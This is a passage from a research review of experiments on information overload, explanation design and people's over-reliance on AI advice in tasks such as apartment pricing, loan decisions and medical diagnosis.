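### Does decision quality rise and then fall?

A popular claim about information overload is that decision quality follows an upside-down U, where the first few facts help but beyond some point each further fact makes the decision worse. Much of the early evidence came from research on shopping. In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974) reported an experiment with 192 housewives that varied the number of brands and the amount of information about each one. They concluded that the results "tend to confirm" that consumers can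 use only a limited amount of information effectively.

Russo (1974) immediately disputed the claim in *More Information Is Better*, a re-evaluation of an earlier experiment by the same group.

In experiments of this kind, the share of people who choose the best brand can fall as the number of brands grows, even if they use the information equally well, because the best brand is harder to pick by chance. Someone choosing at random has a 25% chance of picking it from four brands, but only about a 6% chance from 16. Adding facts about each brand doesn't change these odds. Researchers who multiply brands by facts to get a total "amount of information" may therefore blame overload for a drop caused by the larger number of brands.

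Jacoby later narrowed his claim. *Perspectives on Information Overload* (1984) concluded that people can be overloaded but usually aren't, because they choose what to read and stop early.

Extra text can do harm without overloading a reader's memory, because the reader may spend time on the wrong passages. Suppose a reader has time to check four passages properly. If a tool shows four passages, and there is a 60% chance that one of them contains the fact that exposes the error, the reader finds it 60% of the time. If the tool shows 12, the chance that the fact is there rises to 90%, but a reader who picks four at random finds it only 30% of the time. If the tool puts the most useful passages first, a reader who starts at the top still finds the fact 60% of the time. Whether extra text does harm therefore depends partly on how easily readers can tell which parts to skip.

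People can also stop reading early and accept the AI's advice, because it has already given them an answer. Shoppers usually don't face this risk.

### How researchers measure load

No single measure captures load completely. The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance.

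| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | People rate the demands of a task, usually afterwards | They may have nothing to compare the task with, and a low rating may mean that they didn't try |
| Response time | More time is taken as a sign of more load | A slow reader may be careful, and a fast one may have given up |
| Second task | People also respond to something else, such as a tone, and slower responses suggest less spare capacity | The extra task adds load and may change how people do the main one |
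| Eye and brain measures | Sensors record pupil size, eye movements or brain activity | The signals also respond to light, stress or movement, and most need special equipment |

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues found in *COGAM* (2020) that these measures can disagree. They compared three ways of showing how a model estimates house prices: simple bars, a line graph for each feature of the house, and their own design, COGAM, which kept a few informative line graphs and turned the rest into bars or left them out.

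In a preliminary study with 305 people, Abdul and colleagues estimated how much each element of a chart added to reading time. Assuming that their equation uses natural logarithms, each extra bar lengthened reading time by about 5%, each graph of a straight line by about 7%, and each rising or falling section of a curve by about 4%. Ten extra bars would lengthen it by about 60%. But the equation explained only about a third of the variation in reading time, so the number of elements is only a rough guide to how long a chart takes to read.

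In the main study, 398 people studied one kind of chart and then tried to redraw it from memory. People with the full set of line graphs took longer to read them and remembered them less accurately than people with bars or COGAM. Yet their ratings of mental effort were not significantly different, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference. The average rating was 5.77 on a seven-point scale. Abdul and colleagues suspect that everyone found the task demanding and that people couldn't compare their chart with the others because they saw only one.

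The full line graphs were the hardest charts to read and remember, but also the most useful. When people could look at their chart again while working out how a change to the house would affect the price, they were most accurate with the line graphs and least accurate with the bars (p < 0.0001). A chart can therefore impose more load and still help people more, at least while they can keep looking at it. The study didn't test whether people could catch a model's mistakes. Only about a fifth of those who attempted the survey passed its chart-reading test, so typical users would probably find all three charts harder.

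### Seeing the formula and missing the error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of New York apartments. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its estimate. In the first two experiments, the formula used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same estimates, so only the presentation of the model differed.

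The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to create a large error in the model's estimate. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 because the formula didn't account for how unusual this combination is. A participant who noticed this could choose a much lower price. The table shows whether people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people who didn't.

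| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning (p < 0.001), no clear difference with it |

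Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula drew attention away from the apartment's odd layout. The third experiment fits this explanation because people had looked closely at each apartment before the formula could distract them.

But anchoring could also explain this. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's estimate before they saw it. Those who knew the two-feature formula could guess well, so they may have anchored on a price that was too high. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead. The researchers therefore removed the guessing step from the fourth experiment. People who saw the formula still corrected the error less, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole explanation.

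In the fourth experiment, the warning was a line of red text saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It led people to move further from the model's estimate. For the apartment used in the earlier experiments, it also nearly eliminated the difference between people who saw the formula and those who didn't (p = 0.996). Some difference may have remained for an even stranger apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = 0.10).

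A harm that is significant without the warning but not with it doesn't by itself prove that the warning reduced the harm. That requires directly comparing the size of the harm with and without the warning. If the researchers estimated both with about the same precision, their published test statistics imply a p-value for this comparison of about 0.01 for the original apartment and 0.19 for the more unusual one. The evidence that the warning reduced the harm is therefore good for the original apartment and weak for the other.

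### Was it really overload?

The experiments show convincingly that displaying a formula can make people worse at correcting a large error, but the evidence that overload is the cause is weaker. If it were, a formula with eight features should have done more harm than one with two. But the number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the error, which is why the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. Two features are also unlikely to fill anyone's working memory. The formula may instead have given people something else to look at, or made the estimate seem well founded.

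The evidence of overload is better for ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight parts of the formula made less accurate estimates than the other groups given a model (p = 0.007 and p < 0.001). But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this pattern after the experiments and had not predicted it. The longer formula also gave the number of rooms a negative weight, which may have looked like a mistake, so people may have been confused by that weight rather than by the formula's length.

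The warning is a promising remedy whatever the cause, but it works only if software can tell which cases are unusual. The researchers suggest training a second model to do this. It could recognise that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is unusual, but many of a chatbot's errors are in answers to ordinary questions.

### The "transparency paradox" is a theory

In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) offer a mathematical account of how explanations overload people. The account is based on theory and computer simulation and includes no new data from people, but they write that a test with human participants is under way.

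Their model follows a person's sense of control over the decision, which they call autonomy. They argue that reading an explanation makes people question their own judgment, which uses up working memory and leaves them feeling less in control. Apart from random fluctuations, autonomy grows or shrinks at this rate for every ten minutes of work:

rate = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

Here I is the amount of information, from 0 to 5. The rate is +0.04 at level 1, turns negative at about level 1.5, and reaches −0.26 at level 4. The person disengages when autonomy falls below a threshold. At level 4, the model predicts that this takes about 25 minutes on average for someone with a typical working memory.

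A separate formula gives the quality of decisions:

quality = 10 × I × e^(−0.04 × I²)

The first part of the formula rises with I and the exponential part falls, so Margondai and Mouloua assumed rather than found that quality rises and then falls. They report that across 5,000 simulations per condition, the average path of autonomy came within 2% of the theory's predictions. But the simulations used the same equations as the theory, so the match shows only that the calculations are consistent.

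Even the position of the peak is uncertain. With the published settings, the formula reaches its maximum at 1 ÷ √(2 × 0.04), or about 3.5, but the best level in the paper's results is 2.0. Neither number is a reliable guide for designers deciding how much to show.

The model is also of little use for understanding over-reliance. Margondai and Mouloua count people as disengaged when they stop using the AI, switch to deciding alone or accept fewer of its recommendations. Someone who is too tired to check the recommendations and accepts them all would not show most of these signs.

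### What the human data behind the theory show

Margondai and Mouloua cite a 2021 study of physicians as evidence that explanations can overload people. They report that people were right 55% of the time with explanations of the whole model and 81% to 87% with explanations of single predictions. Herm's *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (2023) reports the same figures from an experiment with medical students, so Margondai and Mouloua may have cited the wrong study.

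Herm asked 246 students to decide whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19. Each student judged one image without an explanation and one with each of five kinds of explanation, and rated the mental effort from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Median effort | Correct | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 |
| How the whole model works | 5 | 55% | 52 |
| What change to the image would alter the result | 5 | 65% | 50 |
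| Similar images | 4 | 68% | 60 |
| Why the model did not give the other result | 3 | 81% | 39 |
| Which part of the image mattered | 2 | 87% | 35 |

Of the five kinds of explanation, explanations of the whole model, which Herm describes as containing the most information, were among the most demanding and led to the lowest accuracy. But people did even worse with no explanation, and found the task more demanding. The results suggest that some kinds of explanation are much easier to use than others, but they don't show that too much explanation is worse than none.

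The experiment also can't show whether easier explanations helped people catch errors. The AI was right about 96% of the time on its test images, and Herm doesn't report separately how people did when it was wrong. Students may have understood the images better or found it easier to follow an AI that was usually right. Herm warns that fast answers could be a sign of over-reliance. Each kind of explanation also came with only two X-rays, so one unusually clear image could have affected the scores, although a physician checked that the tasks were equally difficult.

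Another medical study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), gave people increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's advice on breast cancer. It concludes that overly complex explanations can add to mental load, and that short, clear explanations focused on relevant information are most likely to reduce it. But it cites earlier work that found no significant difference in mental load between people who had explanations and people who had only the AI's output.

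### Three ways extra material does harm

Calling every bad effect of extra material "overload" hides differences that matter for fixing it.

A reader may miss an error in the AI's advice among the extra details. In the apartment experiments, everyone could see that the apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom, but people who were also shown a formula responded less to that oddity. Missing an error in this way increases over-reliance but gives people no reason to reject right answers. Pointing to the relevant detail should help, as the red warning did.

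Irrelevant text can also make a reader doubt a right answer. This seems to have happened in Goyal and colleagues' experiment when the background paragraph was on topic but irrelevant to the answer. One paragraph is too short to overload most people, so readers probably understood it but wrongly took it as evidence against the answer. Shortening it might not help, and the designer would have to remove it or say why it is there.

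A large display can make people distrust an AI. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) quotes an interviewee who described getting "30 plots slapped down" and feeling overwhelmed and angry at the AI, and who said they then wouldn't trust it "either way". Someone who reacts like this may reject right and wrong answers alike. This is one person's account, but it shows that overload doesn't always lead to over-reliance.

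Finally, a tired reader may stop checking and defer to the AI. The clearest sign of this is in Zhang, Tong and colleagues' experiment, where over-reliance rose as participants worked through a long series of biographies. But the researchers didn't vary the amount of text shown with each judgment, so their results don't show that longer explanations tire people enough to matter.

Long material doesn't always have these effects. Neither the full articles in Irons and colleagues' study nor the ten Wikipedia paragraphs in Si and colleagues' experiment seem to have made people less accurate. Both contained evidence people could use, and people had a reason to read it.

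### When the work feels easy and errors still pass

A fluent explanation from an AI can persuade people to accept a wrong answer without tiring or confusing them. This problem needs a different remedy from overload, because a short argument may be as persuasive as a long one.

The table shows the pattern one would expect from each kind of harm. The entries are predictions and not measurements.

| What happens | Load | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
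|---|---|---|---|
| The reader misses the error among details | Often high | Little change | More |
| Irrelevant text casts doubt on the answer | Low or high | Fewer | Little change or fewer |
| A tired reader defers to the AI | High, then falling as checking stops | More | More |
| The AI's argument persuades the reader | Low | More | More |

Researchers can't tell from the acceptance rates alone whether readers were tired or persuaded. They would also need to see how cognitive load and reading time change during the task. Tired readers should check carefully at first and less carefully later, while a persuasive argument should influence readers from the first answer.

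Irons and colleagues' results are consistent with explanations persuading people. Participants who saw explanations reported the lowest workload of the three groups but caught the fewest errors, so a team that chose a display by its workload score would have picked the one with which people missed the most errors.

An AI's confidence score can also make decisions feel easier. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, had 288 people approve or reject eight loan applications. One group worked without AI. The other five saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy on test data. Four of those groups also saw an explanation in one of these styles:

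- three similar applications
- the weight the AI gave to each detail, such as income
- a rule that led to the prediction
- counterfactuals, which show changes to the application that would have reversed the prediction

After each decision, participants rated its difficulty on a seven-point scale. They rated decisions about 0.4 points easier when the AI's confidence was high, and their odds of agreeing with it were about 3.4 times as high. Someone who agreed with 60% of low-confidence predictions, for example, would agree with about 84% of high-confidence ones.

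Relying more on an AI when it is confident makes sense if its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Participants were more accurate when the AI's confidence was high. But Cau and Spano had not adjusted the confidence scores to match how often the AI was right, and they note that people tended to follow wrong predictions made with high confidence. Participants were also told the AI was 83% accurate, although it was right on only five of the eight loans. They had no way to tell which confident predictions were wrong, and the lower difficulty rating did not help them identify these.

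Counterfactuals had a more encouraging but less certain effect. In the planned analysis, no explanation style improved accuracy significantly at the study's strict threshold of 0.01, though counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015). Cau and Spano then analyzed right and wrong AI predictions separately. The usual reading of such results is that the statistical model uses wrong predictions as its baseline. On that reading, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right, because the two published coefficients nearly cancel out (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03).

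That would be a real reduction in over-reliance, and it came from counterfactuals, the style that people found hardest to understand. Participants rated them significantly less understandable than feature weights, which didn't clearly improve accuracy. Counterfactuals were also linked to lower difficulty ratings when the AI was right (p = 0.0009). Perhaps the suggested changes made sense for good predictions and looked odd for bad ones, so a difficult case alerted people to an error. But each group had only about 48 people, and this was one of several analyses that Cau and Spano ran after their main tests, so the result needs repeating.

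Very low load may itself be harmful. Contrary to Herm's expectation, the students who reported the least effort were not the most accurate. Herm suggests that people may become careless when a task demands too little of them. Only 46 of the 1,476 ratings were in the lowest effort category, so the result could be due to chance.

A workload score is therefore useful only alongside the share of errors people catch. If a new display lowers the workload and people catch at least as many errors, it has probably made checking easier. If they catch fewer, the workload may have dropped because they are checking less.

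## Do expertise, training and motivation change the result?

Experienced professionals accept fewer wrong AI answers than beginners, but they still accept many, and explanations have rarely protected them. Even doctors trained to use AI do worse when its advice is wrong. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising. Enjoying effortful thinking has made no consistent difference.

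### Can help for beginners burden experts?

Research on teaching suggests that experts and beginners need different material. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of a paper by Kalyuga and colleagues, explains that guidance that helps novices can make experts do worse. Experts already know the patterns this guidance spells out, so the repetition takes up their working memory.

A recent meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod drew on 176 results from 60 studies, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. In one experiment, *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students learned about statistical data analysis with or without added explanations. The researchers made some of them relative "experts" by giving them a clearer introduction. The reversal appeared when students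 had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it.

If the effect holds for AI advice, a background paragraph or detailed explanation should help a layperson more than a specialist, and may distract the specialist. These experiments measured learning, so they don't directly predict over-reliance. Specialists may also be better at noticing when an explanation is wrong. A proper test would give novices and experts the same AI answers, with and without the same explanation, and compare how much the explanation changed over-reliance in each group. Most trials with professionals have instead compared different kinds of help within one profession.

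### How much does experience protect people?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
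|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so a test with a very accurate AI would have shown almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

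*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a stronger effect in a trial with 20 doctors training in radiology. More training was protective, with an odds ratio of 0.09 for being misled. At that ratio, if a junior doctor had a 50% chance of being misled, a senior doctor's chance would be about 8%. An effect this large in such a small group is probably an overestimate, and the researchers call for a larger study.

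Professional status alone is weak protection against over-reliance. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, even though they learned after each case whether the AI had been right.

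The participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so they often seem to have had doubts without acting on them. They came from an online survey panel and reported their own professions. Most were nurses, who may rarely make diagnoses of this kind. Specialists working in their own field might do better.

People who gain the most from good advice may also be the most vulnerable to bad advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that AI support could be especially useful to inexperienced clinicians. But participants' accuracy was 62.5% when the system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one.

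Practice at the task doesn't solve the problem either. DeepMind's practised raters were better at judging facts without help, but seeing the AI's full argument still made them less accurate.

### Do explanations rescue clinicians from a bad AI?

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in the medical journal JAMA in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this directly. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

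The researchers asked each clinician to judge two cases without AI, three with an ordinary AI model and three with a deliberately biased one. They randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see image-based explanations with the AI's predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from this accuracy in percentage points.

| AI model | Without explanations | With explanations |
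|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the explanations, the biased model did about 2.3 points less harm, but this difference could easily be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have slightly increased the harm or removed up to about two thirds of it, but they are unlikely to have removed it all.

Jabbour suggests that clinicians first have to understand what an explanation means. Even when they do, a highlighted part of an X-ray may not let them verify the diagnosis.

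A trial with specialists also found little benefit from explanations. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant. These are overall figures, so they don't show what happened when the AI was wrong.

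There is at least one more favourable result. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites one in which explanations improved clinicians' performance, measured by whether they accepted right recommendations and rejected wrong ones. But this combined score can rise just because clinicians accept more right advice, even if they reject no more of the wrong advice.

### True statements that support a wrong diagnosis

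Written explanations can be riskier for clinicians than visual ones. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested both with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI gave no explanation for one set of 20 X-rays, a heatmap of the areas that influenced its advice for another, a written explanation for a third, and both for the fourth.

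When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Averaged over right and wrong advice, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four kinds of display.

Three expert radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Participants were most easily misled when the AI's diagnosis was wrong but its written explanation was mostly correct. They were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. A doctor who checks the details and finds them correct may become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

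Combining text with a heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when right diagnoses came with mostly correct explanations and wrong ones with poor explanations. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the quality of the advice, the combination seemed to lower accuracy by about 3.9 points (p = 0.06). The benefit therefore depends on the AI giving visibly worse explanations when it is wrong, which designers can't count on.

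The participants didn't recognise these differences. They ranked the AI with written explanations highest and thought the one with heatmaps was 17% less accurate, although all four were equally accurate. They had a good reason to try hard, because Kayser and colleagues doubled the pay of the top fifth of performers.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Two trials published in 2026 gave specialists help from language models. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

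| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning and a diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning never came with a correct explanation, so that row has a single figure.

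Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The reasoning did much better than the list of five diagnoses, but radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with it as with the plain answer. It therefore doesn't appear to have reduced over-reliance, although it may have helped radiologists accept correct diagnoses. They followed 91% to 94% of correct diagnoses with the reasoning and 81% to 90% with the plain answer.

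GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. If radiologists follow nine in ten of the AI's correct diagnoses, a five-point advantage in its accuracy could raise theirs by up to about 4.5 points. The gap between these two groups was 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = 0.016), but it had no significant benefit in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They note that this second comparison leaves out cases in which AI support made a larger difference.

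The list of five diagnoses seems to have been the most dangerous format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. Srinivasan and Thomason's counter-explanations, by contrast, gave doctors reasons to doubt the AI's answer.

The trial found no clear sign of expertise reversal. The model's reasoning was about three times as long as its plain answer (189 words compared with 63), yet it didn't seem to burden specialists. On cases in their own subspecialty, they did 13.0 points better with the reasoning than without AI (p = 0.003), and 7.9 points better with the plain answer (p = 0.057). But the model was also more accurate when it reasoned, and the trial had no novices for comparison.

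### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied evidence that an AI had selected to support its own answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

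Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their response to wrong advice depended strongly on whether they thought a citation supported it.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right at first, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

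The last row shows relative self-reliance, which leaves out errors that the doctor and the AI shared. By a simple test, the difference between 34.8% and 92.0% is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it is based on only 48 decisions, some of them made by the same doctors.

It is less clear that the citations caused the doctors to give up their right answers. The researchers didn't vary how well the citations supported the AI's answer, and the doctors rated the citations after seeing that answer. A doctor who already found the answer persuasive may have read the passages more generously. Some wrong answers may also have been closer to the truth, which would make them easier to believe and to support with a passage.

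Even so, the result is a reason for caution about relying on citations as a safeguard. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. The passages that helped people in earlier experiments often contradicted the wrong answer or contained nothing to support it. To test whether apparent support causes over-reliance, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic.

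### Does it help to learn about the AI?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that wrong advice harmed doctors' performance despite their general training in AI. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

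Physicians who received error-free recommendations chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations included errors. If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, accuracy in the altered ones must have fallen by about 29 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

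In the trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from accepting the AI's errors. Every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have accepted even more of the errors.

Brief general warnings appear to have little effect on how much people rely on AI. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment in which showing medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much of its diagnostic advice they took. In another experiment, an intervention that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

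Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail have had better results. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Cabrera and colleagues gave people such descriptions in tasks from three domains, people checked errors better and relied on the AI more appropriately.

Suppose a medical chatbot is wrong on 5% of questions overall but on 30% of questions about children's doses. A notice about children's doses lets people check the answers most likely to be wrong and keep accepting the more reliable ones, whereas a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes gives them no reason to check one answer more than another. The red warning about unusual apartments in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment worked similarly, because it pointed to a particular problem in a particular case.

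This approach only works if someone has already found the pattern of failures. That may be harder for a general chatbot than for a system with one narrow task, and a description could become outdated when the developer updates the model. It also can't help with errors that follow no pattern a reader could recognise.

### Do people who enjoy thinking do better?

Need for cognition, a trait measured by questionnaire, is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. One might expect people who score highly to examine explanations more carefully and reject more wrong advice.

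Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people in their loan experiment and another on job candidates. They compared what they call model-centric explanations, such as rules, with explanations that showed how each feature of a case affected the AI's prediction.

When the AI was right, its confidence had the largest effect, with high confidence multiplying the odds of a correct decision by about 2.8. Explanations based on the features of the case multiplied the odds by about 1.5 compared with model-centric explanations.

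When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect of feature-based explanations seemed to depend on how much the reader enjoys thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Cau and Spano report that these explanations reduced over-reliance from 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition, but raised it from 17% to 24% among people with a high need. They suggest that people who enjoy thinking may use a detailed explanation to persuade themselves to accept a wrong prediction.

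The evidence for this possibility is weak. The result comes from 133 decisions and is only just significant (p = 0.041). The reduction among people with a low need for cognition isn't significant by itself (p = 0.10).

The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the published coefficients. For the job-candidate task, the coefficients imply that over-reliance fell from about 81% to 62% in the low group and rose from about 67% to 80% in the high group. These changes go in the same directions as the reported percentages, but the levels are very different. Cau and Spano are also unclear about how they formed the groups, describing a median split in one place and a comparison of the two ends of the scale in another.

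The difference between the two kinds of explanation also varies between experiments. The "model-centric" explanation was a rule behind a single prediction in the loan experiment, but a summary of the model's general behaviour in the job experiment.

Earlier findings are mixed too. Cau and Spano cite research suggesting that people with a high need for cognition benefit more from designs that make them think, such as those that show an explanation only after they make a first decision. But Cau and Spano also cite more recent studies in which such designs were not enough to reduce over-reliance in this group.

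In the loan experiment, need for cognition had no overall effect on accuracy or cognitive load. In the job experiment, where people could ask for explanations, people with a high need for cognition reported more confidence but didn't accept fewer wrong predictions. The reanalysis uses data from the same two experiments, so it isn't independent evidence of a hidden effect.

Need for cognition is therefore an inconsistent moderator, so designers have no good basis for using it to decide who sees which explanation.

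## How much should be shown, and in what form?

A sensible default is to show the answer alongside a short passage from the source that could prove it wrong, and to keep the AI's reasons and the full document one click away. Nobody appears to have tested this whole arrangement. The case for it comes from separate experiments on how much to show, when to show it and how easily people can reach the rest.

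### Does part of an explanation work as well as all of it?

A designer can shorten an explanation by leaving out some of the reasoning for the reader to supply. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested such partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 proofread text. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance in both tasks, but full explanations reduced it more.

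Full explanations may have done better because people could check them easily. Suppose an AI recommends a 10 km route and explains that its two stretches of road are 4 km and 6 km long. On the map, the second stretch is 9 km, so the route is actually 13 km, longer than an 11 km alternative. A reader who compares the full explanation with the map can see that the 6 should be a 9. A partial explanation might mention only the 4 km stretch, which is correct, so the reader would have to add up the rest of the route to find the mistake. Similarly, if a proofreading AI changes "was" to "were" and explains that the subject is plural, anyone who knows the rule can check the subject.

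This advantage depends on having something to check the explanation against, which readers of a factual claim often lack. The result therefore supports showing full explanations when readers can check each part against something in view, but not in general.

Partial explanations also depend on the reader's ability to finish the reasoning. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) looks back at the 2025 experiments and reports that people engaged when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. Partial explanations may therefore help least on the hardest questions.

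### Should people decide before they see the AI's answer?

A designer can also keep the material the same and change when people see it. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt quick judgment to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

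Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient to remove correctly for 75% of the meals. The three designs were:

- People answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
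- People waited 30 seconds before the suggestion and explanation appeared.
- People saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.

For comparison, participants also worked without AI or with the AI's suggestion and explanation visible from the start. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Visible from the start | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
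| AI's wrong choice accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct where the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The third row can be calculated from the rows above and below it, given that a quarter of the AI's choices were wrong. For the forcing designs, this gives (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.67.

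The forcing designs raised the share of AI errors that people caught from 36% to 52% (p = 0.003), and seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points where the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, people who used these designs still did much worse than people without AI. The benefit was also less clear for the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement ingredient. Over-reliance on that measure was 30% with the suggestion visible from the start and 26% with the forcing designs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

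The published results combine the three designs, so they don't show how well deciding first works on its own. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but the experiment may have been too small to detect any.

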